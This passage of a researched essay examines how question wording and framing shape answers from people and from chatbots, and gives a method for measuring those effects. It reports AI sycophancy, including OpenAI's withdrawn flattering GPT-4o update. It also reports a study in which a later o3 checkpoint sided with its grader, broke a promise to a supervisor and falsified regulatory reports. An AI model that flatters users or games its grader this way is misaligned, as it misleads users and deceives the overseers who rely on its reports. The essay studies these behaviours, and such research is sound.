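- B has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody.

The other group read about the same programmes, described in terms of deaths. With C, 400 people die for certain. With D, there is a one-third chance that nobody dies and a two-thirds chance that 600 people die. A and C have the same outcome, as do B and D, and all four have the same expected number of survivors. But 72% chose the certain option when the outcomes were described as lives saved, and 22% chose it when they were described as deaths.

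Later studies reproduced the result but found a smaller effect on average. In *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (2014), Richard Klein and colleagues repeated the experiment with more than 6,000 people in 36 samples and found an effect of about 0.6 standard deviations, roughly half the original. Anton Kühberger's meta-analysis *The Influence of Framing on Risky Decisions* (1998) covered 136 papers with many variations on the problem and found an average effect of about 0.3 standard deviations, which psychologists usually call small to moderate.

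The psychologist David Mandel suggested that the framing effect may arise because readers take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200 and "400 people will die" to mean at least 400, in which case A really is better than C. Simmons and Nelson reran the experiment with "exactly" added, and the framing effect persisted. Mandel disputed what their replication showed, but Fisher (2020), in *Meaning and framing*, notes that other researchers also failed to confirm Mandel's results. The "at least" reading probably explains at most part of the effect.

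### Three accounts of why wording matters

John Zaller and Stanley Feldman argue in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (1992) that most people have partly conflicting considerations about most issues rather than a finished opinion, and they answer from whichever ones come to mind. The word "welfare" makes people think of fraud, and a question about American reporters makes them think of fairness. This account also explains why the same person often gives different answers to the same question a few months apart.

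Krosnick's 1991 account is based on the effort that answering takes. To answer well, people have to work out what the question asks, search their memory, form a judgment and fit it to the options. People who are tired, bored or find the question too hard take shortcuts, such as agreeing with whatever the interviewer reads out. This fits acquiescence well, and it also fits the opinions on the trade bill. It fits the answers about the reporters less well, since someone who changes an answer to be consistent is arguably making more effort.

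The remaining account, which McKenzie and colleagues used to defend framing effects, is that a speaker's choice between equivalent descriptions can convey information. The evidence for this information account starts with an experiment involving a glass of water.

### What a half-full glass tells a listener

Craig McKenzie and Jonathan Nelson published the experiments in 2003, in *What a Speaker's Choice of Frame Reveals*. In the listener's version, which Fisher reproduces, Mary leaves a glass on the kitchen table, goes out of the room and returns to find that its contents have changed. She describes it by saying "The glass is half full", or in another condition "half empty". Participants then judged whether the glass had more likely been full or empty before. McKenzie and Nelson did the same with glasses that were one-quarter and three-quarters full. These percentages of people thought the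 glass had been full:

| Water in the glass now | Mary's word is "full" | Mary's word is "empty" |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 35% | 94% |
| One half | 50% | 80% |
| Three quarters | 56% | 79% |

In each row, both descriptions fit the same amount of water, but listeners drew different conclusions about the past because people tend to mention whichever quantity has grown. For example, people tend to call a glass "half full" when someone has just filled it halfway and "half empty" when someone has just drunk half of it.

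They were right to do so if speakers talk this way. McKenzie and Nelson tested speakers too, and Honda, Shirasuna and colleagues (2018), in *Do People Explicitly Make a Frame Choice Based on the Reference Point?*, repeated that task in Japanese with 200 people. Participants read that a 500 ml glass now held 250 ml. Among those who read that it had started empty, 40% chose "half full", compared with 21% of those who read that it had started full.

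Bayes' rule turns these speaking habits into an inference. Suppose a listener thinks at first that the glass was equally likely to have started empty or full. After hearing "half full",

$$P(\text{started empty} \mid \text{"half full"}) = \frac{0.40}{0.40 + 0.21} \approx 0.66$$

After hearing "half empty", the same calculation gives 0.60/(0.60 + 0.79), or about 0.43. The statements are logically equivalent, but a listener who ignored the difference between them would be ignoring evidence. In *Framing Effects and Rationality*, Sher and McKenzie prove the general result that if some fact makes a speaker more likely to choose one description, hearing that description makes the fact more likely.

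They also explain why so many researchers missed this. A glass that is half full is also half empty, so the same conclusions follow from either fact. But an experimenter has to state the fact in words, so the participant learns that someone said "half full", which is a different fact from someone having said "half empty".

The pattern also appears outside paper questionnaires. Sher and McKenzie had people roll a weighted die six times and describe the result. The die had one black side and five white ones for some people, and the reverse for others. Because black was a surprise for the first group, 83% of them described a result of three black and three white rolls by its black rolls, compared with 36% of the second group.

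McKenzie and Nelson's listeners split evenly when they heard "half full", but 80% gave the same answer when they heard "half empty". The likely reason is that "full" is the default word, so listeners can infer more from the unusual one. *The Framing Preference for Large and Increasing Components* (2021) recalculates the speakers' choices from the 2003 experiments and finds that most preferred "full" at every water level. The same paper cites a Dutch test with sixteen everyday topics, such as the share of unhealthy fats in supermarket food. Participants assumed in 58% of their answers that the quantity in the description had grown. Guessing would give 50%, so the inference also appears outside the water experiments, but it is fairly weak.

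A speaker's wording may also reveal which option they prefer. Sher and McKenzie gave people full descriptions of the two disease programmes, asked which one they preferred, and then had them describe both to a committee. Of those who preferred the certain option, 81% described it in terms of lives saved, compared with 48% of those who preferred the gamble. A committee member who hears "200 people will be saved" therefore has some reason to think the speaker is recommending that programme. It is unsettled whether this explains Tversky and Kahneman's result, and Sher and McKenzie themselves wrote "we do not know".

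Skilled readers should show smaller framing effects if the effects come from careless reading, as the effort account holds, but larger ones if they come from picking up what a speaker implies, as the information account holds. Holmes and colleagues tested this with 1,593 people. In their first experiment, participants read a report that girls do just as well as boys at maths, or the same report with the two groups swapped. This wording describes the groups as equal but makes the one named second the standard. People who scored better on a separate test of inferring what such sentences imply were more likely to say that the second group has more natural talent. That result supports the information account, at least for this kind of sentence.

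The study also shows a risk of relying on what wording implies. Participants correctly understood the implication, but it was a stereotype that contradicted the evidence in front of them. A speaker's wording is evidence of what the speaker thinks, but the speaker can be wrong.

Sometimes the wording reflects nothing relevant. In another experiment by Honda and colleagues, people looked at a picture of an almost empty or almost full glass and estimated its contents, then described a second glass that was half full. Of those who had seen the nearly empty glass, 52% chose "half full", compared with 33% of those who had seen the nearly full one. Nobody mentioned the first picture when explaining the choice. A listener who took "half full" as a sign that someone had just filled the glass would have been misled by what the speaker happened to see a minute before. Similarly, a tenant who writes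 "Isn't my boiler dangerous?" may have smelled gas, or may have just watched a news item about an explosion.

### When wording matters less

The results for the indifferent Germans suggest that wording most influences people who have no settled view. Opinions can also settle with time. CBS News and The New York Times asked Americans whether the war in Iraq had been worth the costs, using either "the result of the war" or "removing Saddam Hussein from power". The second wording drew more support early in the war, but Frankovic reports that the difference was small or absent in later polls.

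Noticing the wording can also reduce its effect. In the first experiment by Holmes and colleagues, 29% of participants did not mention the sentences comparing girls and boys when they explained what had influenced them. Of these, 77% called boys naturally better when boys were the standard and 35% did when girls were, a gap of 42 points. Among participants who did mention the sentences, the figures were 51% and 29%, a gap of 22 points. Noticing helped only when there was a stereotype to reject, and not when the sentence compared, say, people from Montana with people from Wyoming.

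Some wording effects depend on the country. Schuman and Presser found that adding the word "freedom" to a question made Americans more willing to allow speeches against religion. Silber, Tvinnereim and colleagues (2022), in *Lack of replication or generalization?*, repeated the experiment in the United States and ten other countries. The effect appeared in the United States and four of the others, all places where people value freedom especially highly, so a loaded word apparently affects answers only when it carries that weight for the reader.

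The most useful finding for a questioner is that opposing framings weaken each other. In *The Structure of Political Argument and the Logic of Issue Framing* (2004), Paul Sniderman and Sean Theriault asked whether a hate group should be allowed to hold a rally. 85% were in favour when the question stressed free speech, compared with 45% when it stressed public safety. But they objected that in real politics people usually hear both sides. When respondents heard both considerations, they mostly answered in line with the values they already held.

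Dennis Chong and James Druckman found limits to framing effects in *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007). They first had people rate arguments for and against a plan to restrict urban growth, then gave other participants different combinations of those arguments. Two strong arguments on opposite sides largely cancelled out. A strong argument beat a weak one even when participants saw the weak one twice. An argument counted as strong if the raters found it persuasive, whether or not it was true. A questioner can therefore still steer the answer by pairing a strong argument for one side with a weak one for the other.

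These experiments are about competing arguments more than equivalent wordings, because free speech and public safety are different reasons. Druckman had tested equivalent wordings in *Political Preference Formation* (2004), using problems like the one about the disease. The framing effects mostly disappeared when participants also read the opposite description. This is the best evidence that a questioner can undo a framing effect by including both descriptions. Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024) reviewed the field and concluded that framing is powerful but not inevitable, because people can always reframe an issue for themselves.

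### A checklist for writing a question

The experiments suggest the following habits. Since they come from research on people, they are only a starting point for questioning a chatbot.

1. Turn a yes-or-no question around and ask that version as well. If the answer is "no" both to "Should the landlord be allowed to keep this boiler?" and to "Should the law forbid him to keep it?", there may be no firm view behind either. (Rugg; Hippler and Schwarz)
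2. Name the exact thing you want to know about. A question about a programme and a question about the people it serves can have different correct answers. (welfare and the poor)
3. Use the plainest verb that fits, and take nothing for granted that you haven't checked. "Has the boiler leaked?" is safer than "How badly has the boiler leaked?" (Loftus and Palmer)
4. Offer a choice between positions instead of a statement to agree with. (the two statements about crime)
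5. Say that "I don't know" is an acceptable answer, and include the middle position if there is one. (the obscure trade bill; marijuana penalties)
6. Give both halves of a figure, as in "200 people will live and 400 will die", and add what is normal. A reader then has less to guess from your choice of words. (Tversky and Kahneman; McKenzie and Nelson)
7. Ask the question you care about most before the related ones, or ask it again in a new conversation. (the Communist and American reporters)
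8. If you mention a reason for one answer, mention the best reason you can find for the other. (Sniderman and Theriault; Chong and Druckman)

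## What in the wording a model responds to

Suppose the tenant asks a chatbot, "How dangerous has my boiler become? I'm fairly sure it isn't safe," and gets an alarming answer. At least four mechanisms could have produced it:

- The model may be continuing a pattern from human text, where alarmed replies often follow alarmed questions.
- It may infer what she believes or wants and move its answer towards that.
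- It may accept that the boiler has become dangerous because her question takes this for granted. This needs no social pressure, and could happen just as easily if the question came from a printed form.
- It may have learned in training that answers people approve of earn higher scores.

Several of these mechanisms can operate at once, but they lead to different predictions. A model that copies human patterns should show human biases. A model that infers the questioner's opinion should react to a hint even if the wording is unfamiliar. If training for approval is responsible, the effect should grow with more of that training and depend on whose approval the model was trained to win.

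### Models do not simply repeat human biases

Tjuatja and colleagues tested nine models on 2,578 pairs of survey questions in 2024 and found that, despite being trained on human text, the models generally did not share people's tendency to agree with whatever a survey puts to them, according to *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026). Tuning on human ratings made models less sensitive to the changes that sway people and more sensitive to other changes.

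Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, studied agreement more closely by asking five models, including GPT-4o, questions about legal texts in English, German and Polish. A neutral version offered two options, such as whether a contract clause was "valid" or "void". Other versions asked "Is this clause valid?", "Do you agree that this clause is valid?", "Don't you agree that this clause is valid?" and "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?"

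In English, all five models said "yes" less often than they had picked "valid", the opposite of what the human bias would produce. GPT-4o picked the first option in 63% of the neutral questions but said "yes" to 37% of the plain yes-or-no versions and 42% of the "do you agree" versions. In German and Polish the wording also changed the answers, but in no consistent direction. Braun concluded that in English the models tend to answer "no", whether it expresses agreement or disagreement.

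The "disagree" questions support this less well than Braun suggests. A consistent model would answer "no" to "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" as often as it picks "valid". GPT-4o picked the first option 2,129 times but answered "no" to the "disagree" questions only 1,476 times. Braun treats that as a rise in "no" answers because GPT-4o picked the other option only 1,265 times, but a model that picks the other option should answer "yes" to a "disagree" question.

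*Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) uses a cleaner measure. It asks both whether an action was wrong and whether it was acceptable, so a consistent model says "yes" exactly once. The bias is

$$\beta = y_{\text{wrong}} + y_{\text{acceptable}} - 1$$

where each $y$ is the share of "yes" answers to that version of the question. A negative value means a lean towards "no". Applied to Braun's English "agree" and "disagree" questions, the formula gives about −2 percentage points for GPT-4o and between +20 and +30 for the other four models, which is a lean towards "yes". The models may have stumbled over the double negative. The neutral question also always listed the later "yes" option first, so a preference for first options would have inflated the baseline. Braun's data show clearly that the format of a question changes the verdict. They are weaker evidence for a general preference for "no".

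Other experiments did find a preference for "yes" or "no", though not in every model. *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared models with people on moral dilemmas. Every model tested except GPT-4o tended to answer "no", so rephrasing the question could reverse the model's decision about the same physical action. People did not show this bias. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* found that some models lean strongly towards "yes" and others strongly towards "no".

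A model that answers "no" to "Is 1+1 equal to 2?" may have the arithmetic wrong, or it may just favour the word "no". *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) separates these cases by asking the same question again as a multiple-choice item. If the model picks the right option there, the yes-or-no format caused the error.

Even in a simple reading exercise, changing the answer format can make a model's answers inconsistent. In *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber (2026) gave three small models a story in which a girl finds maths too easy and a boy is scared of failing it. When asked who is bad at maths, Google's Gemma answered "undetermined" if it had three options and "the boy" if it could write freely. When asked to rate the statement "The boy is bad at math", it strongly disagreed. The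 researchers also warn that a model whose answers resemble human answers may have reached them by a different process.

### What the pretrained model contributes

Training text still matters, even if models do not copy human survey habits. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) tests which stage of training gives a model its biases. Two older open models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, had learned to follow instructions from different sets of examples, and the researchers swapped the sets. Models trained on the same examples should end up with similar biases if the examples cause them, but each model should keep its own pattern if the biases come from pretraining, the earlier stage of learning to predict text.

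Across 32 biases, including framing effects, the patterns of bias followed the pretrained model more closely than the instruction-training examples. A similar comparison using versions of Llama 2 and Mistral gave the same result. But instruction training could still change a bias. On a scale from −1 to 1, both pretrained models scored close to zero on a bias towards accepting arguments with believable conclusions. After the original instruction training, T5 scored +0.50 and OLMo scored −0.32.

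Itzhak and colleagues interpret this as a latent tendency that instruction training brings out. That seems reasonable, but OLMo and T5 differ in design as well as in training text, so the swap can't show that the text alone is responsible. The swap also does little to explain where a preference for one answer word comes from.

### Question order and the QQ equality

Question order allows a more exact comparison, because its effect on people's answers follows a regular pattern. In September 1997 the polling company Gallup asked Americans whether Bill Clinton and Al Gore were honest and trustworthy. Clinton got 50% when his name came first and 57% when it came after Gore's. Gore got 68% when first and 60% when second. But the share of people who called one man honest and the other not was 22.1% in one order and 22.5% in the other.

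Under the QQ equality, this share should be the same in both orders. QQ stands for "quantum question", because the prediction comes from a theory of judgment that borrows the mathematics of quantum measurement. *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (Kang, 2026) reports that earlier researchers found the equality held closely across 72 datasets, mostly national surveys.

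Nothing quantum has to happen in anyone's head for this to work. Kang proves that a simple habit of repetition also produces the equality. Suppose 40% of people just repeat their first answer and everyone else answers each question independently. Gore's rating when he comes second is then

$$0.4 \times 50\% + 0.6 \times 68\% \approx 61\%$$

and Clinton's is about 57%, both close to the real figures. Only those who don't repeat can give two different answers, and their chance of doing so is the same in either order, so the equality holds. The share comes out at 30%, higher than the real 22%, presumably because people who trusted one man tended to trust the other.

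Kang tested the equality on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with 18 pairs of questions. Ten came from historical surveys, three repeated some of these with the names changed, and five were new. Kang recorded the probability of each permitted answer to the first question, put each answer into the conversation in turn, and recorded the probabilities for the second question. He then reversed the order of the questions. In 13 of the 18 pairs, this changed the share of differing answers by more than two percentage points.

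These results don't show that the model reacts to order differently from people, because its answers were saturated, meaning that one answer had almost all the probability. In 17 of the 18 pairs, that probability was above 99% at most of the points Kang measured. The equality is about how many members of a mixed population give two different answers, while a saturated model resembles one respondent who says the same thing every time. Its share of differing answers tends to be near 0% or 100%, so a single flipped answer can change the result from a perfect pass to a total failure.

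A result that satisfies the equality is just as hard to interpret. For one pair of questions, the model always answered "no" to both in one order. In the other order, it answered "yes" to both with a probability of 39% and "no" to both with a probability of 61%. These figures are averages over two ways of labelling the options. Order had a large effect, but the two answers always matched, so the pair satisfied the equality.

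Swapping the letters A and B between the options changed the verdict on four of the 13 pairs that used letters. Telling the model to answer as a survey respondent from the relevant year left seven of eight pairs saturated. The results show that this model reacted to order and to arbitrary letters, which is a practical problem whatever the cause. Kang concludes that they don't identify a mechanism.

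### How a stated opinion reaches the answer

The best evidence on how a model handles the asker's opinion comes from studying the model's internals. In *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied three open models: Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. They used science questions that a model answered correctly on its own but got wrong when the user added something like "I believe the answer is (B)". For about a third of the questions Llama demonstrably knew, at least one wrong suggestion changed its answer.

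A language model processes text in layers, each containing attention heads that carry information from earlier words to later ones. Llama has 32 layers and 1,024 heads. Chen and colleagues used a technique called activation patching. They ran each question with and without the opinion, copied one head's output from the run without the opinion into the run with it, and checked whether the model returned to the correct answer. If it did, that head had helped carry the opinion's influence.

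They also needed to distinguish the heads that carry an opinion from those that select whichever answer the model gives. So they added a run with no opinion, in which the correct answer moved from, say, (D) to (B). The model's letter changed in this run too, but because the correct letter had changed.

In Llama, the user's opinion began to affect the final position in the prompt, where the answer forms, at around layer 12, but the model didn't select an answer until layer 17. A small group of attention heads before layer 17 mattered only when the user had stated an opinion, and Chen and colleagues call these opinion heads. Patching the four most influential ones cut the share of sycophantic answers from 100% to 13.5%. The share started at 100% because they had kept only the questions where the model went along with the opinion. Switching off a single opinion head completely, a cruder intervention,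 raised accuracy by up to 44 percentage points when the user stated a wrong opinion and lowered ordinary accuracy by at most six. In Mistral and Gemma, the opinion was spread over more heads.

These heads did more than copy a letter. They seem to carry a pointer to the answer the user favours, which later layers use to look up that answer. Eight of the ten most influential heads were the same when the user described hydrogen as the lightest element instead of naming it, and eight of ten also matched when the user objected after the model's first answer and proposed another. Transplanting the heads' output into an unrelated question had only about a fifth of the effect of transplanting an answer-selecting head's output, as one would expect if the pointer no longer had anything to point to.

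When the user wrote "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" without suggesting another answer, only four of the ten most influential attention heads were the same as when the user stated an opinion. Several of the others held the model's original, correct answer and apparently suppressed it. A remedy aimed at stated opinions may therefore do nothing to stop a model from changing its answer when a user asks whether it is sure.

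Chen and colleagues then compared Llama with its pretrained version, which had not been tuned to act as an assistant. The pretrained version already had seven of the ten most influential early heads. Tuning left the answer-selecting heads almost unchanged but more than doubled the average effect of the strongest opinion heads, from 0.051 to 0.116 on a scale where 1 means patching the head fully restores the original answer.

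This comparison connects three of the four mechanisms. Predicting text seems enough to teach a model that a stated answer is likely to come up again, and later training strengthens the habit. The pretrained model's prompt asserted "The answer is (B)", with no user to please. So these heads may respond to any asserted answer, whoever asserts it, which would fit Shapira and colleagues' finding that models give too much weight to a user's belief as evidence. The experiments didn't test whether the heads distinguish the user's opinion from anyone else's, and they covered only small models and questions with a definite answer.

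### Accepting what the question takes for granted

A model can also accept a presupposition, such as the danger in "How dangerous has my boiler become?", when nobody has stated an opinion.

In *Social Sycophancy*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens. They collected 3,027 requests for personal advice with human-written replies, then had eight models answer the same requests. Another model judged that 90% of the models' replies went along with the assumptions in the request, compared with 60% of the human replies. In one request, someone who had nearly been hit by a car while longboarding asked how to become more fearless. A person replied that fear was a valuable friend, while GPT-4o offered strategies for rebuilding confidence.

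Cheng and colleagues treat accepting a request's assumptions as a form of sycophancy, in which the model protects the user's self-image by not correcting them. But a model could also accept them because it reads a question such as "How do I become more fearless?" as an instruction, in which case it would give the same tips whether a person or a program asked. The study's results hint that politeness doesn't fully explain the behaviour. The two Mistral models reassured users least often, but Gemini was the least likely to accept a request's assumptions. If a single tendency to please users caused both behaviours, the same models would probably have scored lowest on both.

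A better test would keep the false assumption the same and vary whether a correction could offend anyone. Shapira and colleagues ran a similar test for stated opinions. They told models that the user would never see the answer, and this made little difference. The result could well be the same for assumptions, although their task was different.

### Training that rewards approval

In spring 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because it flattered people. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update reached all users on Friday 25 April. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. On Sunday OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

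Among other changes, the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI thought the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It noted that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. In an earlier statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

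The tests before release had the same weakness as the training. Automatic evaluations looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and released the update because of the users' reactions.

This is good evidence that a change in training made the model more sycophantic, since the earlier version behaved better. It is weaker evidence about which change was responsible, because OpenAI had combined several, including changes to how the model used memories of past conversations, and called its explanation an early assessment. Cheng and colleagues found that human preference datasets used to train models also reward social sycophancy, which gives the general idea some independent support.

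A year later, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled experiment, reported in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, to test whether models learn to try to satisfy the grader, the automated process that scores their answers in training. This is hard to tell from a model's behavior, because a model that tries to satisfy the grader and one that tries to do what its users want behave identically as long as the grader rewards what users want.

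Højmark and colleagues therefore taught models that the two disagreed. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts in which the grader prefers one style of Python code and users prefer another. A second copy learned the reverse. They then measured

$$\text{grader gap} = R(\text{grader wants } f,\ \text{users want the opposite}) - R(\text{users want } f,\ \text{grader wants the opposite})$$

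where $R$ is how often the model's code has feature $f$. A positive gap means the model sides with the grader.

Teaching a model only what the grader wants would not have worked, because the model could take the grader's taste as a clue to what users want. In early trials, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership made a similar inference. It read that EU law favoured a certain style, concluded that the leadership must favour it too, and adopted it. Teaching the model that the grader and users want conflicting things rules out this kind of inference, so the method separates inference about the user from the pursuit of reward.

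They applied it to four checkpoints (copies saved partway through training) of OpenAI's o3, from a run that trained for ability and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later checkpoints sided more with the grader, though the increase was clear on some tasks and uncertain on others. Which side the checkpoints took in conflicts between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed little.

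The pattern also appeared when honesty was at stake. In one task the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then needed that tool to finish the job. These percentages show how often it broke the promise:

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

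In each case the model also believed that OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded. The late checkpoint was more honest than the early one when it thought the grader rewarded honesty, so a test of honesty alone could have made it look like an improvement. In a second test, where the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified regulatory reports, the gap was again small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one.

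To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three other models, each to please a known party: the user, the grader or the leadership. On short Python tasks, the measurement identified the right party every time. On the three other sets of tasks, it showed the model trained to please users slightly favouring the grader, and they attribute this to that model's weaker training.

None of this directly measures how a chatbot reacts to a leading question, since most of the tasks involved writing code and the beliefs came from extra training, not from the prompt. But a prompt can sometimes have a similar effect. In a hand-picked example from *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of text in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even ones, and the model answered 4.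 In a comment on the LessWrong post about this work, *Measuring reward seeking via contrastive belief updates*, one of the researchers thought the method could also measure sycophancy, but said they had not explored such uses much.

### Whose goal gets through

The test for an effective objective was to keep the oracle and change the questioner. If the tenant writes "I believe the boiler is dangerous" and her landlord writes "I believe the boiler is safe", a model that follows stated opinions will move towards each of them in turn. This mechanism transfers the questioner's belief, and it transfers their goal only when the belief matches the answer they want. A father who writes "I'm afraid my daughter's boiler is dangerous" wants to hear that it is safe, but the same mechanism will push the answer towards danger. Experiments in which the user endorses an option can't show whether the model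 is following the user's belief or their goal.

Presuppositions also pass on whatever the questioner put into them, deliberately or by accident. The tenant may ask how dangerous the boiler has become because she wants a new one, or because she copied the question from a website. If the website belongs to a company that sells boilers, the question passes on the company's goal.

When a model is trained for approval, what it learns depends on who scores its answers. A thumbs-up from the user rewards what the user wants to hear. An automated grader can reward the opposite, as it did when the user wanted an odd number. If an answer leans in a direction the user never suggested, the cause may be the developer's scoring as well as the user's wording.

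Some patterns that models learn from human text may carry the questioner's goal into the answer, but others don't. An alarmed reply to an alarmed question repeats the questioner's mood, and perhaps her aim. A preference for "no", for the first option or for the letter A usually adds only error, because it pushes the answer the same way whether the tenant or the landlord asks the question. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' moral judgments were highly sensitive even to changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", a sensitivity that serves nobody's goal.

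Someone who knows about such an error can still use it. A landlord who has noticed that a chatbot leans towards "no" can ask "Is the boiler dangerous?" instead of "Is the boiler safe?" to make a reassuring answer more likely.

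## Measuring how much of an answer the questioner set

When a chatbot tells the tenant that her boiler is dangerous, she can't tell from that one answer how much her wording contributed. She needs to compare it with the answers to differently worded questions about the same boiler, and to check how much the answers vary when the same question is repeated. This method resembles a split-ballot experiment, with the advantage that a chatbot in a new session has no memory of the other version. It measures only the effect of wording, so it can easily miss a questioner who steers by choosing which questions to ask.

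### Running the test

1. Write down the facts and put them, word for word, into every prompt. If one version mentions a fifteen-year-old boiler and another just an old one, the answers may differ because the information does.
2. Write matched wordings: one that favours "yes", one that favours "no", and one as neutral as possible. Add a plain paraphrase of the neutral version, which should make no difference. Deciding which versions count as the same question takes knowledge of the subject, as *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) points out.
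3. Have several people check that the wordings ask the same thing. Show them each pair and ask whether someone could sensibly answer the two differently, and whether either version hints at a fact that the other doesn't. This check would probably have caught "welfare" and "assistance to the poor".
4. Randomise the order of the answer options and any letters attached to them. Otherwise a habit of picking the first option can look like an effect of wording.
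5. Ask each wording many times, each time in a new session, and leave the model's usual randomness switched on. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, drew 20 answers per question for this reason. If a model gives in to the user 20% of the time, its most probable answer is still to hold firm, so a test that records only the most probable answer would show no effect at all.
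6. Compare the change across wordings with the change across repeats, and then with the change that the plain paraphrase causes.

Comparing the effect of a wording change with that of a paraphrase can overturn a result. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers. Paraphrasing a single sentence changed 14.1%, so the first figure is weak evidence of gender bias. In another medical dataset, 14 of 24 effects were larger than the variation between repeats, but 12 of those 14 did not clearly exceed the effect of a paraphrase. The paraphrase has to change about as many words as the wording under test, because heavier rewriting changes more answers.

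With only one question and twenty repeats of each wording, the standard error of the difference between two wordings is around 16 percentage points when the answers split about evenly, so only a shift of more than 31 points can be distinguished from chance. A hundred repeats of each wording lower that threshold to 14 points, but more repeats can't make up for having too few questions. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) reports 1.35 million separate calls to ten models but covers only twenty moral dilemmas, so it bases its margins of error on the number of dilemmas.

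### Four ways to express the result

Suppose the test gives these invented probabilities of a "yes":

| Question | Favourable wording | Unfavourable wording |
|---|---|---|
| Does an old boiler need a yearly inspection? | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Is it worth replacing a working boiler of this age? | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Would a new boiler pay for itself in ten years? | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Will a well-serviced boiler fail this winter? | 0.15 | 0.05 |

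Call the two probabilities for question $i$ $p_i^+$ and $p_i^-$, and the number of questions $N$. The flip rate is the chance that an answer to one wording differs from an answer to the other:

$$F = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \left[p_i^+(1-p_i^-) + p_i^-(1-p_i^+)\right]$$

The flip rate here is 38%, but two answers to the same wording would differ 29% of the time, so the change of wording adds only about nine points. For each question the excess is exactly $(p_i^+-p_i^-)^2$, so a shift of 40 points adds 16 points to the flip rate and a shift of 10 points adds one.

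Some researchers count a flip only when a question's most common answer changes. By that count the flip rate is 50%, because the two middle questions go from "yes" to "no". The first question appears unchanged despite its drop from 0.95 to 0.85, which Yang and colleagues also use as their example of a real change that a flip rate misses.

The signed shift keeps the direction:

$$D = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (p_i^+ - p_i^-)$$

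In the example, the signed shift is 25 points towards whatever the wording favours. If a model is merely erratic, its changes in opposite directions tend to cancel, so the signed shift stays near zero even when the flip rate is high. A signed measure can also find a bias that barely affects the flip rate. When Yang and colleagues asked Qwen3-32B whether a short biography described a professor or a nurse, swapping the subject's gender, in either direction, flipped only 0.7 percentage points more answers than a paraphrase did. But changing a man to a woman clearly and consistently shifted the model's underlying scores away from "professor".

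To find out which wording did the moving, compare each one with the model's own answer to the neutral version, $p_i^0$:

$$\Delta_i = p_i^{\text{wording}} - p_i^0$$

If the neutral probability for the replacement question is 0.60, the tenant's wording raised the probability by 10 percentage points and the landlord's lowered it by 30. In *SyPS*, Huang, Fu and Ren (2026) apply this measure to prompts that ask for reassurance or express distress. They found that a model can agree readily with a neutral prompt but hardly react to such cues, or agree less readily but react strongly, so agreement with neutral prompts and reaction to cues need separate figures.

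The answer to a neutrally worded question can itself be slanted, and comparing wordings won't remove that slant. *Advising or Convincing?* (2026) first identifies which side a model prefers, then scores its advice by how far it leans toward that side. If the advice leans that way whichever stance the user requests, the lean can't have come from the user.

### Why no single share describes an oracle

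The fourth measure is the share of the variance in the answers that is due to wording:

$$W = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{wording}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{question}} + \sigma^2_{\text{wording}} + \sigma^2_{\text{interaction}}}$$

The interaction term measures how much the effect of wording varies between questions. In the example, the average probability of "yes" is 0.60 under the favourable wording and 0.35 under the unfavourable one. Each is 0.125 from the overall average of 0.475, so the wording variance is $0.125^2$, or 0.0156. The averages for the four questions are 0.90, 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10, which have a variance of 0.0819. The interaction adds 0.0056, because the middle two questions shift by 40 points and the others by 10. Wording therefore explains about 15% of the variance, the question 79%, and their interaction 5%.

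Without the first and last questions, the wording variance rises to 0.0400, the question variance falls to 0.0025, and wording explains 94% of the total. With only those two questions, it explains less than 2%. The chatbot and its answers are the same in all three cases. A tester could make the chatbot seem almost unaffected by wording, or almost entirely governed by it, just by choosing questions on which it is more settled or less settled.

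The share due to wording also depends on what the total variation includes. *Brittlebench* (2026) includes the variation between repeated runs, and doing the same for single answers to the four boiler questions lowers the share from 15% to 6%.

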